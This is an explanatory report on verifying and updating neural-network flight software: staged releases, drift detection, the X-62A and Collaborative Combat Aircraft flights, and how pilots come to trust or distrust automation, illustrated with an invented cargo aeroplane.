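A staged release limits the harm a bad version can do. The airline might install April's network on 5 per cent of its aeroplanes, which make about 830 landings in a month. If the network fails on 1 landing in 1,000, the airline has a 57 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. It should expect about one failure, compared with 17 if it had updated the whole fleet. But a month's trial lasts until May's version is ready, so a monthly schedule leaves no time to install April's network on the rest of the fleet.

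The airline also needs a way to return to the previous version of the software. Each aeroplane can store that version, and engineers can restore it on the ground. They should decide beforehand what will trigger this, such as two failures of the new version in its first 3,000 landings. With that rule, they would detect a tenfold rise in the failure rate about 80 per cent of the time, and would reject a version whose failure rate had not risen about 4 per cent of the time. Before restoring the old version, engineers need to check that it still suits the aeroplane and does not bring back a fault the update had fixed.

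Smaller rises take much longer to detect. Let p₀ be the normal failure rate and p₁ the higher rate that engineers want to detect. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(1.645√p₀ + 0.84√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, then

n ≈ [(0.01645 + 0.0119) / 0.0001]² ≈ 80,000 landings.

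Over 80,000 landings, engineers would expect 8 failures at the normal rate and 16 at the higher one, and would raise the alarm at 13. The fleet takes nearly five months to make that many landings, and by then it has used five versions. The combined total might show that the versions had become worse, but not which version caused the change.

With a monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 failures, the 8 extra failures during those months add only 0.008 expected hazardous landings. The developers should still consider retraining the network twice a year instead of monthly. Each version would then make 100,000 landings, enough to detect a doubling, although the network would adapt more slowly to new airports and equipment.

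Engineers can get earlier warnings from events that happen more often. If the share of touchdowns outside the zone rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the change would show up after about 800 landings, or a day and a half. This is useful only if the causes of long or short touchdowns also cause hazardous ones. Engineers might get no such warning about a network that lines the aircraft up with a taxiway.

### Data drift

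A network can also get worse without an update. Data drift occurs when the inputs in service start to differ from the training and test data. The camera lens may yellow with age, or an airport may install brighter runway lights. Sometimes the correct response changes while the images stay the same. If the airline starts loading cargo further back, for example, the same view of the runway may require a different pitch command.

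A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference set. Suppose the test landings had an average image brightness of 120, on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 30 between landings. The average over 900 recent landings should then have a standard error of 30/√900 = 1, and would normally stay within about 2 units of 120. An average of 125 would set off an alarm. Other detectors compare the whole distribution of values, or measure how far a single image is from the training data.

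A harmless change may trigger the alarm, because the network may handle brighter images well. A harmful change can also be too small to trigger it. Suppose one airport installs taxiway lights that make the taxiway look like a runway. The lights affect 1 landing in 2,000, and the network lines the aircraft up with the taxiway on half of those. This alone causes 2.5 failures in 10,000 landings, well above the allowance. Even if the lights add 60 units of brightness to each affected image, the fleet's average rises by only 0.03 units.

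Engineers are more likely to detect such problems if they examine each airport separately and check the network's outputs as well as its inputs. After each landing, they can compare the network's estimates of the runway's position with the aeroplane's recorded path. This could reveal the taxiway error even if the images looked normal. They should also keep the original reference set, because a detector that compares each month's images only with the previous month's may never detect a lens that yellows slowly.

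### Options for learning in flight

Engineers can apply this whole procedure to a retrained network because its weights are frozen. If the network instead updated its own weights after every touchdown, the fleet would use 200,000 versions a year, each for a single landing, and engineers would have no fixed version to check before release.

Researchers ran into a small version of this problem with Learn-to-Fly, a NASA method in which an aircraft builds a model of its own motion during flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes two test flights, one with an additional adaptive controller and one without. The aircraft had learned a different model on each flight, so the researchers could not compare the two controllers fairly.

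Developers have three main ways to keep online learning under control:

- **Bounded parameters.** Fixed code keeps a few weights within approved ranges, as in the earlier proof for a family of networks. Engineers can also restrict how far each command may move from the last, the approach in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025).
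- **Learning without authority.** The network learns in shadow operation, with no control over the aeroplane.
- **Periodic approval.** Engineers freeze a copy of what the network has learned, test it like any other update, and install it if it passes.

Without a proof, it is hard to verify the software for every combination of values that even a few bounded weights can take. With three weights, testers could simulate 30,000 landings at each of the eight combinations of minimum and maximum values, but the worst combination might lie between those extremes.

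NASA's work before the F-15 flights described earlier came close to learning without authority over the aircraft. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the flight controls in the project's first phase did not make full use of the models the system had identified. The project as a whole raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, and in 2009 NASA began another project with more emphasis on verification. Learn-to-Fly separated learning from authority within a single flight. A remote pilot took off and switched on the learning mode, and the autopilot took control only afterwards, with no significant jolt at the handover.

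Periodic approval is the best choice for the landing network because it gives engineers a fixed version to test. The developers would give up little by collecting data in service and retraining the network on the ground between flights. Periodic approval cannot help an aeroplane that has just picked up ice, because the controller has to adjust within seconds. Of the three options, only bounded parameters would help in that case.

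### The Air Combat Evolution flights

The fastest publicly known updates to learned flight software were made on the X-62A, the modified F-16 also used to test Guardrails. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used the aircraft to test "agents", programs that had learned to dogfight in simulation. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the aircraft made 12 flights that month for ACE and a second programme, against simulated opponents.

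ACE made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes moving new agents from software-only simulation to simulation with the aircraft's hardware, and then to flight. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the head of the Test Pilot School says agents flew only once simulations showed they were routinely safe. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added them before flight. Engineers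 could then load an agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes load one after takeoff.

A separate set of onboard "safety trips" restricted how the aircraft could fly and helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this system let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. Safety pilots could also disengage the agent independently.

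In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. The safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, and the team reported no violations of the training rules. The programme's manager declined to say who won because the results were classified.

Even if all 21 flights had tested the same software and needed no takeover, they would rule out only takeover rates above 13 per cent per flight. Because the software changed almost every day, the flights are even weaker evidence about any one agent. They are better evidence for the arrangement around the agents, which let a team try new software quickly without an accident. The absence of takeovers also doesn't show how often an agent attempted something unsafe, because a safety trip could have stopped it first. The head of the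 Test Pilot School said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

In 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reported that the X-62A had made 27 autonomous intercepts on eight flights, using a live infrared sensor. In a parallel project, engineers added another company's agent and evaluated stronger safety constraints. The two projects together took about three months.

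### Updates on autonomous combat aircraft

The US Air Force is now applying some of these ideas to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) describes a common architecture that separates mission software from the aircraft. The mission software determines how to carry out a pilot's instructions, and flight software handles basic flying and safety.

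On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A, Anduril's prototype, switched from one company's mission software to another's during a flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, keeping mission software separate is meant to allow frequent updates without risking basic safety. An older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, had made a similar switch a year earlier, according to The War Zone's *MQ-20 Avenger Tests 'Hivemind' AI In Orange Flag Exercise*. Shield AI, which supplied software for that drone, says in *Autonomy for the World* (2025) that it prepared the software in 12 weeks without a simulator of the aircraft's motion. That approach would suit the landing network poorly, because the network's evidence comes mostly from simulation.

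The separation protects an aircraft only if the flight software works. On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvring. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president said that its standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but the new one only about 43. Even 43 flights without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above 7 per cent, and the older autopilot's record was weak evidence for the reliability of a different design on a different kind of aircraft.

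In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, the Air Force official in charge defended the programme's choice to accept more risk in testing to reduce risk in operation. That is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, but it would not justify trying an untested landing network at a busy airport.

Both companies have since received production contracts, awarded in June according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several such aircraft had flown in formation for the first time. These reports show what the aircraft can do, but contain no failure rates for successive software versions. US defence guidance calls for testing to continue after systems enter service, according to Inside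 Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*.

### Investigating an incident

After the YFQ-42A crash, General Atomics stopped flying the type and looked for the cause. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and technical authorities endorsed the corrected software before flights resumed on 21 May.

For the cargo aeroplane, investigators would need the exact software version, the camera images and other inputs, the commands, and the monitor's calculations. If an aeroplane running April's network lands hard, investigators can feed the recorded images to both March's and April's versions. If only April's version gives a dangerous command, the update probably introduced the fault, and the airline should restore March's version. If both give the same dangerous command, restoring March's version won't help, and the airline has to stop landings in those conditions until engineers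 correct the fault.

Replaying the images is not enough, because a different early command would have changed the later images. Investigators should also recreate the landing in a simulator and search earlier flights for milder cases of the same error. Engineers can then retrain the network on some of these cases and keep others for testing. If the network learned online, the aeroplane would also have to record the network's weights before every landing so that investigators could reconstruct the version that failed.

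### Extending authority as evidence grows

One proposal is to give learned software little authority at first and more as it builds a good record. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, manufacturers are likely to begin with narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly. The landing network might first operate on dry runways in daylight with a pilot on board, then on wet runways, and only later under remote supervision.

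The rules for long flights by twin-engine airliners are a useful precedent. US rules long kept most of these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985, the FAA allowed some airlines to fly up to 120 minutes away, and from 1988 up to 180, if their aircraft, engines and maintenance met stricter standards. For 180 minutes, the FAA looked for a rate of about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours or lower. At that rate, a fleet that logs a million engine hours has about 20 shutdowns, enough to reveal a serious change in reliability.

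The comparison works less well for software that changes. Engineers also modify engines, but most of an engine's design and operating record remains relevant afterwards. A retrained network may behave differently in situations where nobody expected a change. If engineers replaced the network every month, each version would produce fewer than two failures at its permitted failure rate. Engines on the same aircraft can share a fault, such as a maintenance error, but wear usually affects them at different times. Every aeroplane with the same version of the network has the same weights, so a fault can appear across the fleet on the same day.

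Giving the landing network more authority also differs from approving an engine for flights farther from an airport. An engine does much the same work in the third hour from an airport as in the first, so experience on shorter flights is relevant to longer ones. A thousand dry landings provide much less evidence of how the network will handle a wet runway.

Staged authority could still work if it depended mainly on the parts that stay the same, including the monitor, the backup controller and the update procedure. A record of good updates is some evidence that the procedure works, but even after 12 in a row, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next update only a 13 in 14 chance of being good. Each new version should therefore start with less authority than the one it replaces, perhaps landing only on dry runways until it has passed its first 3,000 landings. The airline should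 also reduce a version's authority automatically if failures rise, and tell supervisors when it does.

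## How operators come to trust or distrust a system

A captain who supervises the landing network on the invented cargo aeroplane has to judge it from the landings she watches, her training and what her colleagues tell her, because she cannot inspect the network's weights or repeat its test campaign. Psychologists and engineers have studied such judgements since at least the 1980s, mostly with laboratory simulations of factories and vehicles.

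### What people base their trust on

Bonnie Muir, who studied operators of automated plants, argued in an early account that trust in machines grows through stages similar to those described in research on close relationships. In that research, people first trust a partner because they can predict what the partner will do, then because the partner proves dependable, and finally out of faith. But when Muir and Neville Moray gave operators a written description of an automatic controller's purpose, they found the opposite order. The operators began with faith, and dependability and predictability became important later.

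Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reconcile these findings by dropping the fixed stages. In their account, people draw on three kinds of information, in whatever order they get it:

- **Performance** is what the system does and has done, including how reliable it is.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

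On her first day, the captain knows the landing network's purpose from her training but has not seen it perform. After a few months she has watched hundreds of landings. She may never learn much about its process, because the network follows no rules an instructor could teach. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but can collapse quickly when it has only one. That is a reason to expect trust in a neural network to be fragile, since it has to rest mostly on performance.

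Other people's opinions also affect trust. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, frequent false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. A captain may therefore have firm views about a network before she first supervises it.

### From trust to reliance

People tend to use automation they trust, but Lee and See write that workload, self-confidence and perceived risk also affect whether a person intends to rely on a system. Someone who intends to use it may still not have time to switch it on.

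Self-confidence matters because an operator compares the system with herself. Operators in Lee and Moray's experiments tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low. Drivers who used an imperfect navigation aid lost more trust after its errors in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The comparison can be biased against the system. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that reproduced their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

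Workload can produce reliance that looks like overtrust. In one experiment, people detected almost all of an automatic system's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but missed many more when they had other tasks as well. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes a similar conflict in future fighters, whose pilots will have to watch an autopilot while managing the rest of an air battle. If the cargo airline asked a supervisor to watch six landings at once, she might leave a doubtful one alone simply because she was busy with another.

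How much an operator relies on a system also determines what she learns about it next. A captain who takes over every landing at 60 metres never sees the network land the aircraft, so her trust cannot grow. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to use a system constantly and another to avoid it altogether.

### Whether failures weigh more than successes

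In 1992, Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each under manual or automatic control. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly. It dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40, then recovered over several trials. Lee and See conclude from this and later work that trust has inertia, meaning that a fault has its largest effect immediately and part of the effect persists.

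Two faults are too few to compare failures with successes precisely. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) used far more in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures, then tested them on 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one they had not. For each pair, participants chose a picture, received advice from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

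| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Among people who were right from start to finish, one piece of wrong advice cancelled about three pieces of correct advice. This is good evidence that failures have more effect than successes, but it does not show that people overreact to them. Suppose someone simply keeps a running average of how often the aid is right. If the average is m after n trials, then

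a success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 1), and a failure lowers it by m/(n + 1).

When m is 80 per cent, a failure moves the average four times as far as a success. A perfectly rational observer would therefore show a larger asymmetry than many of these participants did.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Under a running average, a failure should count about twice as much as a success for the 70 per cent aid and nine times as much for the 90 per cent aid, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes in trust. Trust also depended on the consequences of bad advice. When participants' first answer was right, their trust fell by 5.0 points if wrong advice led them to a wrong final answer, but by only 3.7 if they rejected the advice, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias.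 However, participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those who followed it may have trusted the aid more beforehand and so had more trust to lose.

If outcome bias also affects supervisors, they will learn too little from near misses. If the landing network steers the aeroplane towards the runway's edge and a gust happens to push it back, a captain might excuse the command, even though it would have damaged the aeroplane in still air.

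Lee and See add that the predictability of a fault can matter more than its size. A small fault with erratic effects reduced trust more than a large, constant error, because people learned to allow for the constant one. They also found that trust was often specific, so a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* similarly reports that fighter pilots who dealt with one unreliable drone did not lose trust in the others. The researcher Joseph Lyons warned that this was a single study and needed repeating.

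Operators who trust each machine separately are being sensible when each has its own faults. Doing this would be a mistake with the cargo fleet, because its aeroplanes share one network and therefore its faults.

### False alarms and missed events

A warning system can give false alarms or miss real problems. In theory, each error should affect a different response. False alarms should reduce compliance, which is how readily people act when an alarm sounds. Misses should make people less willing to leave things alone while the system is silent.

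Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. After practice, each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60 per cent of trials. One alarm gave 32 false alarms but caught all 40 times the gauge left its safe range, while the other missed 32 of the 40 but gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

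| Alarm | Time to respond when a real alarm sounded | Ability to tell real events from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds, on comparable trials | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Students with the alarm that missed events still responded immediately when it sounded, as the theory predicts. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms. They also followed the moving target less accurately while the alarm was silent, although this alarm had never missed an event.

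False alarms had therefore damaged both responses, while misses had damaged only one. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may persuade people that the whole system is poor, because people notice them immediately and find them annoying, while a miss may pass unnoticed. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, is consistent with this. False alarms drew people's gaze towards the instruments that the alarm monitored and away from their other work.

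Each group had only about eight students, and real events were far more common than in aviation. The results are good evidence about the kinds of damage each error does, but they cannot show how a professional would behave after years in which nearly every alarm was false.

### What a supervisor learns from ordinary service

The cargo airline's supervisors would be in exactly that position. Each watches 2,000 landings a year, and the landing function fails on 1 in 10,000, so she should expect

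2,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.2 failures a year,

or one every five years. She has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in her first year and a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in five. A captain with five years of perfect landings behind her could not tell from them whether the function met its target or failed twice as often.

Now suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of landings. Each supervisor then gets 20 false alarms a year. Because the monitor detects nearly every failure, the share of alarms that are real is about

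0.2 / (20 + 0.2) ≈ 1 per cent.

This happens even though the monitor catches 999 in 1,000 failures and stays silent on 99 per cent of good landings. Failures are so rare that even a 1 per cent false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 landings. A supervisor would then hear an alarm only once every two and a half years, and might have forgotten how to respond.

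The alarm means that the backup controller has taken over and that she should check the climb. In this version of the example, she can override the controller. After 60 needless climbs in three years, she may stop checking or cancel a climb to save time. She would be right to believe that the next alarm is probably false, but acting on that belief would still be a bad decision, because cancelling a necessary climb does far more harm than making a needless one. Supervisors need to act on an alarm even when they have good reason to think it is false, and they get no practice in seeing why during ordinary service.

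Supervisors would learn even less about the failures the monitor misses. If there is 1 uncontained failure in 10 million landings, a supervisor would have to work 5,000 years to expect to see one.

Real flight records have a similar limitation. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights by an optionally piloted aircraft between 2021 and 2023. They applied several models of trust, including performance, process and purpose, and looked at trends during normal operation. Such data can show how trust develops when things go well, which is most of what operators experience, but little about how operators respond to a rare and serious failure.

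### Fighter pilots and Auto GCAS

False alarms can matter to professionals, as the case of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, shows. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the US Air Force had cleared for release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots even though the system could save their lives. The system takes control away from them, and they can switch it off.

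Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots answered an online survey about their first impressions of the system and what had changed those impressions. The researchers then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its developers had tested beforehand how late it had to act for pilots not to consider a recovery a nuisance. In these tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. Earlier warning systems had been prone to false alarms and depended on the pilot being conscious and knowing which way was up.

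Three other things raised trust. The pilots had seen the system work in tests, and its designers intended it to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of collision that had happened before. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display moved together as a recovery approached, so the pilots could anticipate it. The recovery was the manoeuvre they had learned in training. In Lee and See's terms, the tests gave them information about performance, while the arrowheads and the familiar manoeuvre helped them understand the process.

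Lyons and colleagues also saw a danger of overtrust. A pilot who believed the system would always save him might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground he could go. They did not report that any of the 15 had done either.

The interviews are useful evidence of why these pilots said they trusted the system, but weaker evidence of what causes trust, since people may not know why their opinions changed. Test pilots also know far more about a new system than the pilots who later receive it. One of the study's co-authors, Skoog, had worked on Auto GCAS. In a later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, trust was related to the pilots' own characteristics, the situation, and what they had learned about the system. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, an earlier case study of the test pilots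 by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, considered the pilots' culture and organisations as well as the technology.

The effect of the reported saves on trust is harder to judge. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes good publicity after the system's first credited save, of an F-16 in Syria, and reports that researchers working to improve trust hoped for more such articles. ASASI lists four confirmed saves, but attributes trust to interviews and surveys of pilots, visibility, and a design process that made the system understandable and improved it in stages. The 15 test pilots did not include saves among the main factors they described, but they had seen the system work for themselves. For an ordinary pilot, who may never need a recovery, a colleague's rescue could be the most persuasive evidence available. These accounts do not show whether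 it is, because they do not compare trust before and after pilots heard about a save.

### Asiana 214 and Überlingen

Accident investigations show that trust is one cause among many. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. During the approach, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers, which left the automatic throttle in a mode that no longer controlled airspeed, but he expected it to maintain the speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target before the crew tried to abandon the landing.

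The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed probably resulted from expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised the crew's management of the descent, their delay in abandoning the landing, their training and the manufacturer's description of a complicated system. The pilot relied on the throttle too much. His trust in it may have been reasonable for the mode he thought it was in, but his knowledge of the process was wrong. Seeing the throttle hold the correct speed more often would have strengthened his expectation without correcting that error.

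On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev airliner over Überlingen, Germany, received contradictory instructions from an air traffic controller and their collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The controller had noticed late that the Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the 757's issued an instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

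Germany's accident investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction, but also that international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. One controller was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had reduced the warning and telephone equipment available to him. The crew had only a few seconds to choose between TCAS and the controller, both plausible sources, and no consistent rule for doing so. It would therefore be misleading to attribute their manoeuvre simply to distrust of TCAS.

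A similar conflict could arise with the cargo aeroplane. If the network's display shows a good approach while the monitor commands a climb, the supervisor will have less than 17 seconds to decide which to believe, and her general level of trust in the aeroplane won't help her choose.

### When past performance stops predicting the future

All these ways of forming trust depend on the system continuing to behave much as it has, and monthly retraining makes that less certain. A supervisor with a year's experience has watched 2,000 landings, but only about 167 by the version now in service. If April's network fails ten times as often as March's did, the fleet will have about 17 failures that month, but each supervisor will have only a 15 per cent chance of seeing at least one. About 85 of the 100 supervisors will see none.

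Trust is slow to change, which makes this worse. When a system's reliability is constant, it helps an operator to rely on old experience, because one odd result should not overturn years of evidence. When the system has just changed, the same habit can lead her to trust the new version too much or too little, because her trust is still based on the old one. Lee and See found that an unreliable start can keep trust and use low even after reliability improves, so supervisors who disliked the first network may keep overriding a much better one.

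In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) note that certifiers often rely on a human pilot to handle risks in untested conditions, but doubt that a person could take over all of an autonomous system's work if it failed. They cite a review of many studies in which people's performance after a failure suffered most when the automation had been carrying out actions itself, as the landing network does. A supervisor may therefore be needed most just after an adaptive system changes, when her experience with it is least relevant.

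An update that improves a system can still mislead its supervisors. Suppose they have learned that the network used in March lands long in a tailwind, so they watch the touchdown point closely on those days. Engineers correct the fault in April, but the new network sometimes drifts sideways in a crosswind. Even if it fails less often overall, supervisors who rely on what they learned in March will be watching for the wrong error.

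## Measuring whether trust matches performance

A supervisor who watches for the wrong error can feel as confident as one who watches for the right one. The airline that operates the invented cargo aeroplane therefore can't judge trust calibration by asking its captains how they feel about the landing network. An evaluator has to compare what each captain does or expects with what the network achieves. It makes sense to start with what captains do, since that affects safety directly, and to use questionnaires and body sensors to help explain it. (The captains' results below are invented too.)

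### Accept and override decisions

Software can record when an operator lets a system act and when she overrides it, without interrupting her. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, distinguishes several behaviours. Compliance is using automation after a prompt, and delegation is handing over a task without one. Intervention is taking manual control, sometimes when the automation was right. The study also lists response time, the delay between an alert and the operator's action.

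A log of decisions does not show why they were made. Workload or company rules can lead a captain to accept a landing whatever she thinks of the network. People may even follow a machine they distrust. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) cites research on simulated emergencies in which people followed robots out of buildings after seeing the robots make dangerous mistakes.

Whether the operator was right to accept also depends on how well she would have done herself. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a rule from Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities: the system's actual probability of success (P_auto), the user's estimate of it (P_trust) and the user's own probability of success when working manually (P_man).

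Overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

Undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose the network lands in the right zone on 960 of 1,000 wet approaches, but a captain believes the figure is 999. Under this rule, she overtrusts the network if she could manage 980 by hand, but not if she could manage only 940, because then she is right to let it land. Even in that case her estimate is too high, and she may watch less carefully because of it.

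### Telling good outputs from bad

Suppose three captains each supervise 200 simulated landings and accept or override the network's plan in each one. The plan is right in 160 landings and wrong in 40. A captain decides correctly by accepting a right plan or overriding a wrong one.

| Captain | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | All plans accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
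| A | 155 of 160 | 30 of 40 | 92.5% | 82.5% | 1.2 |
| B | 130 of 160 | 30 of 40 | 80% | 70% | 0.2 |
| C | 150 of 160 | 10 of 40 | 80% | 90% | 2.2 |

A relies on the network too often, accepting 92.5 per cent of its plans when only 80 per cent are right. B and C both accept 80 per cent, so their average reliance matches the network's reliability. But B can hardly tell a good plan from a bad one. Her decisions were right 70 per cent of the time, and she could have expected 68 per cent by accepting 80 per cent of the plans at random.

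The last column measures this ability to discriminate. Signal-detection theory assumes that every plan gives the captain an impression of how safe it looks. The impressions from right and wrong plans form two overlapping bell curves, and she accepts any plan that looks safer than some cut-off. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right plans accepted) − z(share of wrong plans accepted),

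where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For B, d′ = z(0.8125) − z(0.75) = 0.89 − 0.67, or about 0.2. For C, it is z(0.9375) − z(0.25) = 1.53 + 0.67, or 2.2. A captain who becomes more cautious moves her cut-off and accepts fewer plans, but her d′ stays the same.

Matching the acceptance rate to the system's reliability is therefore a poor goal by itself. If A kept her d′ of 1.2 but accepted only 80 per cent of plans, she would make about 160 correct decisions instead of 165, because she would accept 10 fewer wrong plans but override 15 more right ones. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong plan does more harm than overriding a right one, as it does in landing. If a needless override does one unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does ten, A's errors do 305 units of harm, B's 330 and C's 110. Overriding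 every plan would do 160 units, so A and B would do less harm if they never used the network.

The Patriot air-defence system shows how much discrimination between correct and incorrect identifications can matter. In the 2003 Iraq war, according to Razin and Alexander, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had the time and ability to examine the tracks and stop both engagements. Razin and Alexander say that training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information. An evaluator who counted only how often the operators accepted correct identifications would have missed this problem.

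Measuring d′ requires many system errors. With 40 wrong plans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for B's d′ runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so B may be unable to tell right plans from wrong ones. A supervisor in ordinary service sees a failure about once in five years, so collecting 40 would take 200 years. The evaluator therefore has to create failures in a simulator, but a captain who meets a failure in one of every five landings soon learns to expect them. Her d′ may then be higher than it would be after a year of perfect landings.

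### Monitoring behaviour

When a system almost always works, an evaluator learns little from whether operators accept or override its output. A captain who studies the network's display on every approach may have the same record as one who looks out of the window instead, until something goes wrong. An eye tracker can distinguish them by recording how long and how often each looks at the display.

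A captain might look at the display for 4 of the last 17 seconds on dry runways and 9 on wet ones. This suggests she has learned to watch the network more closely where it does worse. The gaps between her glances matter as well as her total looking time. If she has 3 seconds to stop a sideways drift and needs 1.5 to react, any gap longer than 1.5 seconds could make her too late.

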